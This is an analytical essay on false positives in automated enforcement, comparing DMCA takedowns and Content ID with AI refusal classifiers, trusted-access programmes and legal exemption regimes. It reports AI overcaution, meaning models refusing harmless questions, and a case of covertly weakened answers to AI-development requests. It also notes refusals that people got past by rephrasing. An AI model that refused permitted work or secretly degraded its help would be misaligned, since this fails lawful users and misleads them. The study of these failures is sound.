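Suppose an AI provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter blocks 99 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 999,900. It therefore blocks 9,999 harmless requests along with the 99 harmful ones, so only about 1% of its blocks are correct.

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks, which is 99% here. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks, which is 1%. Precision is the share of blocked requests that really are harmful. It depends on both rates and also on the base rate, meaning how common harmful requests are to begin with. If b is the base rate, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

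precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

The table applies this formula to four cases, each with a true-positive rate of 99%. The figures are illustrative because outsiders do not know what share of requests to any AI model is harmful.

| Harmful requests per million | False-positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
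| 100 | 0.15% | 99 | about 1,500 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.15% prevents about 8,500 harmless requests from being blocked, yet 94% of the remaining blocks are still mistakes. In the last row, that share is 50% without any improvement to the filter, because harmful requests are a hundred times as common. This is one reason for a provider to look at whole accounts as well as single requests, since someone who has already sent several suspicious requests is more likely than the average user to mean harm.

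A filter with low precision can still be worth using if the harm it prevents is severe enough. In the first row, the provider blocks about 101 harmless requests for each harmful one, and in the second about 15. Blocking that many might be justified to prevent a pandemic, but not to prevent a rude poem. If nine in ten of the blocked wrongdoers get the same answer from another model, the ratio in the first row rises to about 1,000 harmless requests blocked for each harmful use prevented.

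### Takedown notices

Copyright owners have used automated enforcement for much longer than AI companies have, and researchers have checked some of the results. To qualify for the DMCA's safe harbour, a website or search engine must promptly remove material, or a link to it, when a copyright owner sends a notice claiming infringement. Large copyright owners use software to find the material and send the notices.

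In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield drew a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from the 108 million that a public archive had received over six months of 2013. Nearly all the requests concerned Google's web search, and the archive did not cover YouTube. The researchers and a team of law students examined each request by hand and considered 28.4% questionable.

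In 4.2% of the requests, the material was clearly not the work the sender wanted to protect. A British music industry group looking for songs by the singer Usher asked Google to remove a link to the film *The House of Usher*. A company working for the television network HBO mistook an episode of *New Girl* for the series *Girls*. In 7.3%, the material had features that weigh in favour of fair use, as some remixes and cover versions do. The most common fault, in 10.6% of requests, was that the sender had made the material hard to find, usually by giving the address of a whole page of search results.

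A questionable request can still be a valid one. Urban and colleagues did not have enough information to decide whether each remix was fair use, and a badly addressed request may well concern real piracy. But they also gave senders the benefit of the doubt. In 26% of cases they could not examine the material, because it or the page had gone, and they treated those requests as valid unless something suggested otherwise. Google had also withheld some of the requests it had rejected. (Google helped pay for the research and has an obvious interest in the subject, but it did not review the results before publication.)

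These percentages measure precision. The false-positive rate is unknown because nobody knows how many lawful pages the software checked and correctly left alone. Even if every questionable request was wrong, more than 70% were right, which is far better than the 1% in the first example. The base rate explains much of the difference, since more than two-thirds of the requests concerned sites for sharing or finding files, where infringing copies are common. An AI provider has to check everything its users send, so it can't limit its checks to places where violations are common.

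Even high precision leaves many mistakes at large volumes. Urban and colleagues estimated that about 4.5 million of the 108 million requests named the wrong material. Some senders also seem to have barely checked their software. Several kept sending requests about file-sharing sites that had closed, including MarkMonitor, the company that sent Cox its infringement notices, which sent more than 57,000. Those requests can't have harmed many people, but anyone reviewing the results would probably have noticed the problem.

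Requests sent by people were questionable more often than automated ones. Urban and colleagues examined a second sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, most of which individuals and small businesses had sent themselves. They considered 70.2% questionable. One woman had sent over half of the sample, mostly to complain about written comments she considered defamatory or threatening, and copyright law does not cover such complaints. Without her requests, the figure was 36.8%, still higher than for the automated notices.

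These error rates are old, and the volume of removal requests has grown greatly since. Google's search engine received more than five billion in 2025, many of them for pages it had never listed, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*.

### What YouTube's dispute figures count

YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with reference files that copyright owners supply. When it finds a match, it makes a claim, and the owner can block the video or collect its advertising revenue. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, the system made about 2.5 billion claims that year for 4,454 companies and other owners. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51%, and 67.42% of those disputes ended in their favour.

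Those figures imply that uploaders defeated about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. Some of those claims may have been valid, so 0.35% is not a reliable error rate. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that an uploader also wins if the claimant doesn't respond within 30 days, and a copyright owner might easily let a valid claim lapse if the video earns almost nothing.

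Most of the other distortions make errors look rarer than they are. Over 90% of Content ID claims leave the video online and only redirect the advertising money, so someone who posted a birthday party with a song in the background loses little by not disputing the claim. In 2025 uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals that copyright owners had requested through YouTube's public web form, about 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. The form attracts more abuse, which may explain part of the gap. YouTube judged more than 6% of the requests sent through it to be probable false claims of ownership. But uploaders probably also contest removals more often because they have more to lose.

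Fear also keeps users from objecting. Service providers told Urban and colleagues that most users know little about copyright, find the notices threatening and do not want to argue with a film studio's lawyers. Users who contest a formal takedown notice must also give the sender their name and address. One company that closes accounts after three notices said its users typically ignored the first two and became much keener to object when the third arrived, so their earlier silence evidently did not mean they agreed.

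Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* also misses a few late disputes, because uploaders can object at any time but its figures for the second half of 2023 include only disputes received by the following April. The filter also discourages some lawful use without producing a claim. Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes an Electronic Frontier Foundation white paper about video makers who avoid lawful quotation, or "endlessly edit and re-edit lawful expression", so that the filter won't react.

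Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert avoided these problems in *Out of Tune?* by testing Content ID themselves. They uploaded several thousand videos in private mode and recorded which ones it claimed. It claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone (the false-positive rate) and 55% of those it should have claimed (the true-positive rate).

Bechtold and colleagues consider the matching technology advanced. They blame the wrongful claims on copyright trolls, people who claim rights so they can collect money they aren't owed. They also say that YouTube's rules on who may use Content ID explain most of the imbalance between large and small record companies. They chose the videos to test the system, so the 45% does not apply to an ordinary upload, which may contain no music. But the figure is strong evidence that there can be a great many errors even when the dispute rate is 0.51%.

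### Early tests of AI models

Researchers began testing AI models for needless refusals in 2023. XSTest, one of the first such tests, contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright. OR-Bench, a much larger test from 2024, contains 80,000 AI-written prompts that sound harmful but are not. It found that models that refused more of the harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too.

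The models in those tests are now obsolete, and the questions are also outdated to some extent. These tests can show whether a model reacts to an alarming word, but professionals more often have trouble with requests that really resemble an attacker's. Refusals are also harder to count now that some models give safe partial answers instead.

Whether a chatbot refuses can still depend on how a question is worded. El Touny, whose request for a summary Copilot had refused, ran a short online survey to collect other people's examples. One user had asked ChatGPT about a technical control in the US government's AI Action Plan, and it refused, citing safety, but answered when the user rephrased the question. People who get an answer on the second try are unlikely to complain, so a provider that relied on complaints would miss this kind of error, much as YouTube's dispute figures leave out claims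 that nobody challenged.

### Refusals to reproduce text

In *Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won’t*, Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) tested small open-weight models on prompts from nine categories that risk copyright infringement, including fan fiction, translations and requests for exact text. A filter called SHIELD, which refuses such requests, greatly reduced copying by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. But the filtered model's answers scored only 0.04 for usefulness, compared with 0.37 for a model the team had trained to offer lawful alternatives.

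The usefulness score comes from the SHIELD paper and favours SHIELD. Llama without any filter scored 0.02, lower than with SHIELD, presumably because the score also penalizes infringement. The gap between the two methods therefore doesn't show how much help users lost through refusals alone.

In one example, a user asked for the first 100 words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* to study for school. SHIELD refused, citing the copyright on a different book, *A Brief History of Time*. The model that Sen Sharma and colleagues trained on fair-use cases identified the right book but also declined to quote it, and offered other help. Quoting 100 words of a long novel for private study has a good claim to be fair use, so even this model appears to have refused a lawful request.

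In another example, a user wanted to learn how a commercial data program worked so they could build similar functions. The trained model warned that copying the functions would probably infringe copyright. This advice was doubtful, because copyright generally protects a program's code and not what the program does. The model then supplied original code, so the user still got something useful.

### Fable 5's safety margin

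Anthropic deliberately blocked some harmless requests to Claude Fable 5, a hosted model, as a safety margin, which was especially wide in biology. When the model came out in June 2026, almost all biology questions were blocked. Anthropic said the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find anywhere else, and that it had built a very broad filter because a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

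Biology is particularly hard to filter because an early step of useful research can look like work on a weapon or a poison. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected much higher figures from outside testers. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI are companies that test models, and Agents' Last Exam tests models on long tasks that they carry out on their own.

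| Who reported it | Share blocked or diverted | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one trigger |
| Artificial Analysis | About 8% | Tasks in a collection of ten tests |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | Long tasks |
| Vals AI | Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions |

All four figures could be accurate. A session may contain many requests. If each session had 20, and each request had the same independent chance of triggering a safeguard, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The 5% average also includes everyone who used Fable 5 for tasks such as planning a holiday or tidying a spreadsheet, so a microbiologist could have triggered a safeguard in nearly every session without changing the average much.

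Anthropic's figure also isn't a false-positive rate, because it includes correct blocks. The testers' figures are closer to one, since an exam question with a known answer gives an attacker very little. But the tests contain far more advanced science than ordinary conversations, so a typical user would notice fewer blocks than these figures suggest.

Vals AI's scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, give some idea of how much the filter blocked. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and fell from second place to 94th. The difference in scores comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37% of the test.

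Diverting a blocked request to another model usually hurts the user less than refusing it. Opus 4.8 could answer most of those science questions. Across Vals AI's whole index, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the change of model might not explain the whole gap. Anthropic's own apps diverted blocked requests automatically, but developers using Fable 5 through the API got no answer to them unless they had turned diversion on.

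### The August update

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that had reduced diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests. Its staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then retrained the classifier on new examples produced from those rules. Anthropic expected users to notice the change mostly in everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and said doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical tasks.

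The 85% figure covers both correct and mistaken diversions of biology questions. It does not cover cybersecurity, where mistaken blocks had increased after the June change. Anthropic did not say how many diversions there were before the update, so nobody can convert the percentage into a number of people.

The change is also the same size as that between the first two rows of the opening table. If harmful biology requests are as rare as in that example, most blocked questions may still be harmless even after this very large improvement.

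A company can reduce false positives by making a classifier less sensitive, which lets more harmful requests through, or by making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it did the second. It checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish the true-positive rate before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests.

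Professional biologists gained much less because Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional research or drug development.

Anthropic would not call most of those diversions false positives, because it means to block the requests. The same is true of much security work. Anthropic counts bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their software, among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block. It considers it harmless to take malware apart to see how it works, so blocking that would be a mistake. Someone who does both jobs lawfully might lose access to Fable 5 for both, but Anthropic's error rate would include only the malware block. The total share of work that a filter blocks matters more to a lawful user than the share that the company regards as an error.

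### Matching a work and predicting a use

Content ID and AI classifiers both handle context poorly. A film review may contain the same few seconds of footage as a pirated clip, and an authorized security tester may type the same request as an intruder.

Content ID compares an upload with an existing work, so anyone who knows what is in a video and who owns it can check afterwards whether a claim was right. Bechtold and colleagues measured its errors this way. An AI refusal rests on a prediction about what the user would do with the answer, and that prediction can't be tested because the user never gets the answer. Researchers therefore have to measure mistaken refusals with prompts that experts consider harmless. This leaves out the hardest cases, in which the same words could come from a user with harmless or harmful intentions.

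Trusted access programmes could fill part of that gap. A provider could run its public classifier over vetted users' requests without blocking anything and publish the share that the classifier would have blocked. That share would approximate the false-positive rate for professionals, which is hard to see in an average over all sessions. It would exclude lawful users who never applied or whom the provider turned down.

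The two kinds of filter also need different repairs. Many of Content ID's wrongful claims start with people who claim rights they should not, so YouTube could prevent some of these claims by checking claimants more strictly, without changing the matching software. An AI classifier has no outside claimants. Its mistakes come from the rules its provider wrote and from how well it learned them, and the provider can change both. Anthropic took about two months to replace its biology filter, and it had a commercial reason to hurry because the filter was blocking its own customers.

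Content ID and Fable 5 now often do something milder than blocking, which makes their errors harder to count. Content ID usually leaves a flagged video online and sends its revenue to the copyright claimant, and Fable 5 often passes a question to a weaker model instead of refusing it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the switch appeared in a separate log and not in the answer, so even professional testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

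## Exceptions, notice and appeal for lawful users

A security researcher with a lawful reason to break a digital lock can ask the Librarian of Congress for an exemption, but only once every three years. An exporter of encryption software can usually ship it without asking anyone. If an AI model keeps blocking a penetration tester's requests, the tester has to apply to the company that blocks them.

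### Exemptions from Section 1201

Anyone can petition for an exemption by giving little more than a plain description of the works, the people who want access to them and the obstacle. Supporters must later prove that the ban on breaking access controls is hurting noninfringing uses of a particular class of works, or probably will within three years, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026). Supporters file their evidence, opponents answer, and supporters reply. The Copyright Office then holds hearings on whatever is still unclear. The Register of Copyrights consults the NTIA and makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress decides.

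Exemptions expire after three years unless someone gets them renewed, and security researchers have lost theirs this way. In 2006 the Librarian of Congress let them test music CDs whose copy protection endangered computers. When that exemption expired in 2010, a similar one for video games replaced it, and that one expired in 2012. Researchers then had no such exemption until the Librarian adopted a broader one in 2015, and most of it did not take effect for another year.

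The current exemption covers good-faith security research on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or on someone else's system with the owner's permission. Researchers must work in a setting designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security. The exemption doesn't protect them from liability under other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It also doesn't cover testing AI models for bias, which the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt in 2024.

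Renewing an exemption has become much easier since the 2018 round. A petitioner writes a paragraph or two and signs a declaration that nothing material has changed. Opponents can prevent a quick renewal only with evidence of new legal or factual developments, in which case the petitioner must prove the whole case again. The Copyright Office does read the petitions, and in 2023 it noticed that supporters of one exemption had twice filed much the same statement, saying that a Professor Buster was still working on her series of e-books. It asked for more detail about her progress next time.

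The latest round opened in June 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register reviewed 43 renewal petitions and intends to recommend keeping every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew meaningful opposition. The security research exemption should therefore last until October 2030. The Copyright Office has sorted the medical repair exemption and the new proposals into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due December 7, 2026, and the last written replies are due March 22, 2027. New exemptions would start in October 2027, about 14 months after the petition deadline. A researcher who missed that deadline may have to wait until 2030.

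People who object to the Librarian's rules can sue. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that judges can review those rules in the same way as other agencies' rules. Trade groups for medical equipment manufacturers had brought the case to challenge the repair exemption that is now in dispute again.

A researcher with an exemption may still have no lawful way to get the software she needs, because an exemption does not lift the ban on trafficking in tools. She can legally break the lock on her own car's software, but a company that sells her a program to do it could be liable. She may be able to write the program herself, but the ban's wording covers making tools as well as selling them, and it is unsettled whether this applies to tools made for private use. The permanent exception for security testing allows some tools under certain conditions. A farmer with an exemption to repair a tractor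 is worse off than the researcher, because few farmers can write software that defeats the manufacturer's lock.

### License Exception ENC

Until 2000, most exporters of strong encryption needed the government's approval for particular customers or groups of customers. The January 2000 reforms greatly widened License Exception ENC, a standing permission to export encryption without an individual licence.

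Under the current rules, a company with an ordinary product decides for itself whether the product qualifies. It can start exporting at once and in many cases sends the Commerce Department a list of such products once a year. More sensitive products, including some network equipment, encryption chips and tools for penetration testing, need a technical review. The company submits the specifications and can export to most customers after 30 days, unless officials have paused the waiting period, for example to ask for more information. Some exporters must also report their sales twice a year. Exports to embargoed countries and certain sales to foreign governments still need a licence because the exception does not cover them.

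The encryption export rules are generous to lawful users because exporters may proceed if the government doesn't respond. One review also covers all of a product's later customers, whereas under the old system a company might have applied again for each new buyer. The rules depend less on appeals, which are fairly weak. An exporter can appeal to a senior official in the Commerce Department, but Congress has exempted most export decisions from ordinary court review.

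The ENC exception for encryption would be hard to copy for AI refusals. Officials can review an encryption product once because it works the same way for every buyer, while a model that can write exploits does something different for each user. The government also adopted the broad exception after it had largely given up on keeping strong encryption from foreigners. ENC's success therefore shows that review and reporting are much easier on exporters than licensing, but not that they could contain a capability the government still wanted to restrict.

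### Trusted access for security work

AI companies began with small groups of partners they chose. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally and offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. About 40 organizations were getting access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries. IDM reported that each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and that the company gave priority to operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software and safety testers. A security team outside those groups could use Anthropic's public models but had no general right to apply.

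Both large American providers now take applications. Anthropic reorganized its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October 2026, and OpenAI offers two tiers under the name Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations with paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response and checking whether suspected flaws are real |
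| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organizations | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work |
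| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to specialized cyber models |

Approval does not remove every refusal. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier, and warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work by mistake. OpenAI's Daybreak is off until an administrator enables it and the user or program turns it on for a request. Even a Red organization needs separate approval for the company's most advanced specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber.

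The identity checks are stricter than those for most software. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization must give its legal name, address and registration number, and attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, it must also attest to background checks and company-controlled devices. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key, not just a passkey saved on a phone.

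Applicants also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse, except for some organizations that were already exempt. The default period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI treats data retention separately, so Daybreak approval doesn't entitle a customer to have its data deleted immediately. A company testing a client's systems may therefore have to tell the client that an AI provider will keep records of those systems' weaknesses.

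There is a reasonable argument for asking users for both identity and records. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes controlling access to biology models with an approach borrowed from banks' rules against money laundering. A check at the start cannot detect someone who gradually begins to misuse a service, and monitoring cannot show who was responsible unless identities have been verified.

### Trusted access for biology

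Biologists waited longer for access. After Anthropic improved Fable 5's biology filter in August, a weaker model still handled professional research. *Expanding support for scientists* described the first participants joining a programme the company had set up with the US government. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it says gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Approval for cybersecurity does not carry over, so a laboratory that wants help with both viruses and network intrusions has to apply twice.

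To get access under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organization must propose research that fits its mission. It also needs a channel for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person who oversees access. It must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, and it generally has to cover OpenAI's losses if somebody sues over a use that broke the terms. OpenAI has a separate application for access to its most capable biology models, called GPT-Rosalind.

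### Who is left out

These requirements suit established institutions. An independent security researcher, however skilled, can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation, or similar proof in its own name, must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. It also needs a redacted contract or report, or a client's reference, from the past 12 months. Without the tools that its larger competitors already use, a new firm may struggle to win the clients it needs to qualify.

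Approval normally covers only an organization's own systems. Anthropic requires a further application from firms that serve clients, and does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model. OpenAI reserves Daybreak for internal use and sends companies with outside customers to a partner programme. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they may pass the capabilities on. These reasons for caution are sensible but unrelated to whether a particular test is lawful.

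Biology has a similar problem. *Know Your Scientist* proposes relying on research institutions to vouch for scientists, because they already vet staff and review the safety of experiments. The provider would not have to judge every scientist itself, but a competent biologist between jobs would have nobody to vouch for her.

### Decisions and second chances

Anthropic decides simple applications quickly. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access, which it reviews with the US government. Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without new approval for current models, so organizations that Anthropic chose early have an advantage over those that apply now.

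A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. An accepted applicant can also challenge individual blocks. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to an approved applicant, includes a form for reporting suspected false positives. The form is useful, but Anthropic itself decides whether a block was a mistake.

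OpenAI's customer support can look into a blocked request that was clearly defensive, but it cannot override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. The company recently removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue because of a technical error it found in its own verification process. OpenAI apologized, but it made them apply again and did not promise to restore their access. An appeal to someone outside the company would be most valuable in a case like this, since the users had apparently done nothing wrong.

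### Hidden copy protection and hidden safeguards

People can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about. In 2005 Sony BMG, a record company half owned by Sony, the maker of the Betamax video recorder, sold millions of music CDs with copy protection called XCP. When someone played one on a Windows computer, the disc displayed a licence for them to accept and installed software that limited copying. The licence mentioned a small program but not that the program would hide itself.

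On October 31, 2005, the programmer Mark Russinovich described finding XCP, Sony BMG's copy-protection software, on his own computer. XCP worked like a rootkit, software that conceals files and programs from a computer's owner. It hid anything whose name began with a certain five characters, including other people's software. Players of *World of Warcraft* soon used it to hide cheating programs, and attackers used it to hide malware. Sony BMG's first removal tool created another security hole. The company recalled the discs in November and later settled lawsuits and a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC settlement required Sony BMG to clearly disclose any such software and get consent before installing it.

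Section 1201 may have delayed the discovery's publication. Edward Felten and his student Alex Halderman later told the Copyright Office that they had known of problems with the discs about a month earlier but spent that time consulting lawyers. Their petition led to the 2006 exemption for testing dangerous CDs.

Anthropic's hidden safeguard deceived users about the answers they were getting, though it did not endanger their computers. When Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, it detected requests about developing frontier language models and deliberately gave weaker help without saying so. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers complained within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called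 the practice "appalling", and others accused Anthropic of sabotaging its rivals. The next day the company apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible.

A hidden safeguard is probably harder to work around than a visible one, because an evader can learn from a notice which attempts have failed. Without a notice, someone who gets a mediocre answer may not realize that the model could have done better. This also harms lawful users whom the classifier flags by mistake. They may rely on the bad advice, and they have no reason to rephrase the question, use another model or report an error. Goldman also quotes Anthropic's warning that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version, though those users would at least know about them.

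Anthropic's safeguard would also have been harder for outsiders to discover than Sony BMG's copy protection. Russinovich could inspect his own computer, but Fable 5 runs on the provider's computers, and a weak answer can have many causes. The public found out quickly because Anthropic, unlike Sony BMG, had disclosed what it was doing.

### The three systems compared

| | Section 1201 exemptions | License Exception ENC | AI trusted access |
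|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Librarian of Congress, on the Register's recommendation | The exporter for most products; the Commerce Department reviews sensitive ones | The provider, with the US government for Anthropic's highest tier |
| Published criteria? | Yes, in the statute and official notices | Yes, in regulations | Partly; providers list requirements but keep some discretion and do not explain every refusal |
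| Time to a decision | About 14 months from the petition deadline, once every three years | None for most products; usually 30 days for those needing review | Anthropic aims for two days or two weeks, with no target for its highest tier |
| Appeal | A lawsuit, or a new petition in the next round | To a senior Commerce Department official | A new application to the same company |
| Outside review | Public comments and the courts | Very limited review by the courts | No independent appeal body |

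## Arguments for and against providers judging how their tools are used

Trusted access programmes are based on the assumption that the provider should decide who gets an answer. Many critics of refusals dispute this, and they usually begin by comparing AI models with older general-purpose tools.

### General-purpose tools

The writer Cory Doctorow made the best-known version of this argument in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk he gave in Berlin in December 2011. He said that bank robbers escape on wheels, but nobody asks wheel makers to prevent this, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. A legislature can, however, ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car still works without one. Doctorow thought computers were like wheels, because engineers can build a computer that runs any program, but not one that runs any program except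 those a film studio dislikes. They can only add software to an ordinary computer that monitors what its owner does and interferes with it. Sony BMG's hidden copy protection was one of his examples.

Doctorow's argument fits open-weight models well. A law requiring such a model to keep refusing harmful requests after someone downloads it would have to stop people from retraining it on their own computers, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. The argument is weaker for a hosted model because its provider, unlike a wheel maker, can refuse to write ransomware and still answer questions about tax or poetry. But his warning about surveillance still applies to classifiers that scan every request.

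The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made a similar argument in court in April 2026, when its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) supported Anthropic against the music publishers suing it over song lyrics. EFF called models such as Claude general-purpose tools, like the video recorder, and said people use them for far more than generating lyrics. It warned that the licensing system the publishers wanted would leave AI development to the few companies that could afford licenses. In a statement that August, EFF (2026) said courts should be reluctant to decide in advance which tools foster human creativity.

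EFF was arguing about fair use, and it objects to copyright owners getting a legal veto over a tool. The company it supported refuses many requests. Someone could accept EFF's argument and still think Anthropic should refuse to help with malware.

Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, argues that responsibility should generally stay with the person who breaks the law. A company that might owe enormous damages for its customers' misconduct may decide not to build a useful product. Lyons thinks the Cox ruling protects online services even when the provider could monitor its customers, and he expects it to cover most AI developers whose users generate infringing pictures on their own initiative.

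Holding users responsible works only if someone can catch them and they can pay for the harm. A ransomware gang abroad may never face a court, and no damages award would make up for an epidemic. For harms that money can repair, such as song piracy, Lyons has a much stronger argument.

### Private firms in place of courts

Other critics worry less about the tool than about who makes the decision. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the law professor Lawrence Lessig warned that software could enforce its makers' rules more completely than the law had, leaving no room for exceptions such as fair use. AI refusals raise the same worry. Unlike a judge, who hears both sides, gives reasons and can be overruled, a classifier blocks a request within seconds, before the user has done anything. The company that writes the classifier's rules also has competitors and a reputation to think about.

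Defenders of refusals answer that a provider doesn't need to hold a hearing before declining to help someone, just as plumbers and lawyers routinely turn down work without one. The provider isn't ruling on the user's guilt or imposing a fine, and the user can try another company, a library or a colleague.

The argument that refused users can go elsewhere is a good one when another provider offers the same capability. But a refusal prevents the least harm in those cases, because an attacker can go elsewhere too. When nobody else offers the capability, a refusal may prevent a great deal of harm, but it is also much closer to a ban for lawful users. The case for an outside appeal is therefore strongest for the refusals that could prevent the most harm.

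### Gatekeepers

The main economic argument for policing comes from *Gatekeepers*, a 1986 paper by the law professor Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman defines a gatekeeper as someone who can disrupt wrongdoing by withholding cooperation. For example, an accountant who won't approve false accounts can stop a fraudulent share sale without catching or punishing anyone.

Kraakman thought the law should make gatekeepers liable only when the misconduct was serious and hard to deter by punishing wrongdoers, which is plausible for ransomware but not for a plagiarized essay. He also wanted evidence that gatekeepers lacked enough reason of their own to act. The large AI providers already refuse many requests without a general legal duty, so a new duty would matter mostly for their less careful competitors.

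Kraakman's remaining conditions are harder for AI to meet. Gatekeepers must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have, and the law must be able to make them detect it at reasonable cost. Open-weight models, which trail the best hosted ones by about half a year, give wrongdoers such an alternative. The cost of detection is also high if it includes the lawful work that providers block by mistake.

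William Landes and Douglas Lichtman applied similar reasoning to copyright in *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2003). Suing the company that serves thousands of file sharers costs much less than suing each of them. They considered liability for the company more attractive when infringement does more harm, the product's lawful uses are worth less, the company can cheaply modify the product to prevent infringement, and suing the company saves more in enforcement. These considerations conflict for a hosted model. The provider's ability to change the model overnight favors liability, but the enormous value of the model's lawful uses weighs against it.

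Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, suggests that companies that provide access to AI models may be the "least-cost avoiders", the parties able to prevent misuse at the lowest cost. He opposes bans on open-weight models and doubts that export controls work, so he prefers that providers monitor their own services. His main example is distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on another model's answers. Only the provider can see the new accounts, payment details and patterns of questions that reveal it.

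But Stout's example also shows how much a well-placed gatekeeper can miss. He cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic was the victim, so it had a strong reason to notice. A provider has less reason to look for harm to strangers, which is an argument for liability, but it may be no better at finding that harm than at finding harm to itself.

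Liability can also make a provider too cautious. Suppose an answer is worth $50 to a security tester and earns the provider 5 cents. If the provider must pay for misuse, it will be tempted to refuse whenever its expected liability exceeds 5 cents, even though the tester loses $50. Losing customers will discourage some of these refusals, but only if a competitor is willing to take the same risk.

### Pharmacists and locksmiths

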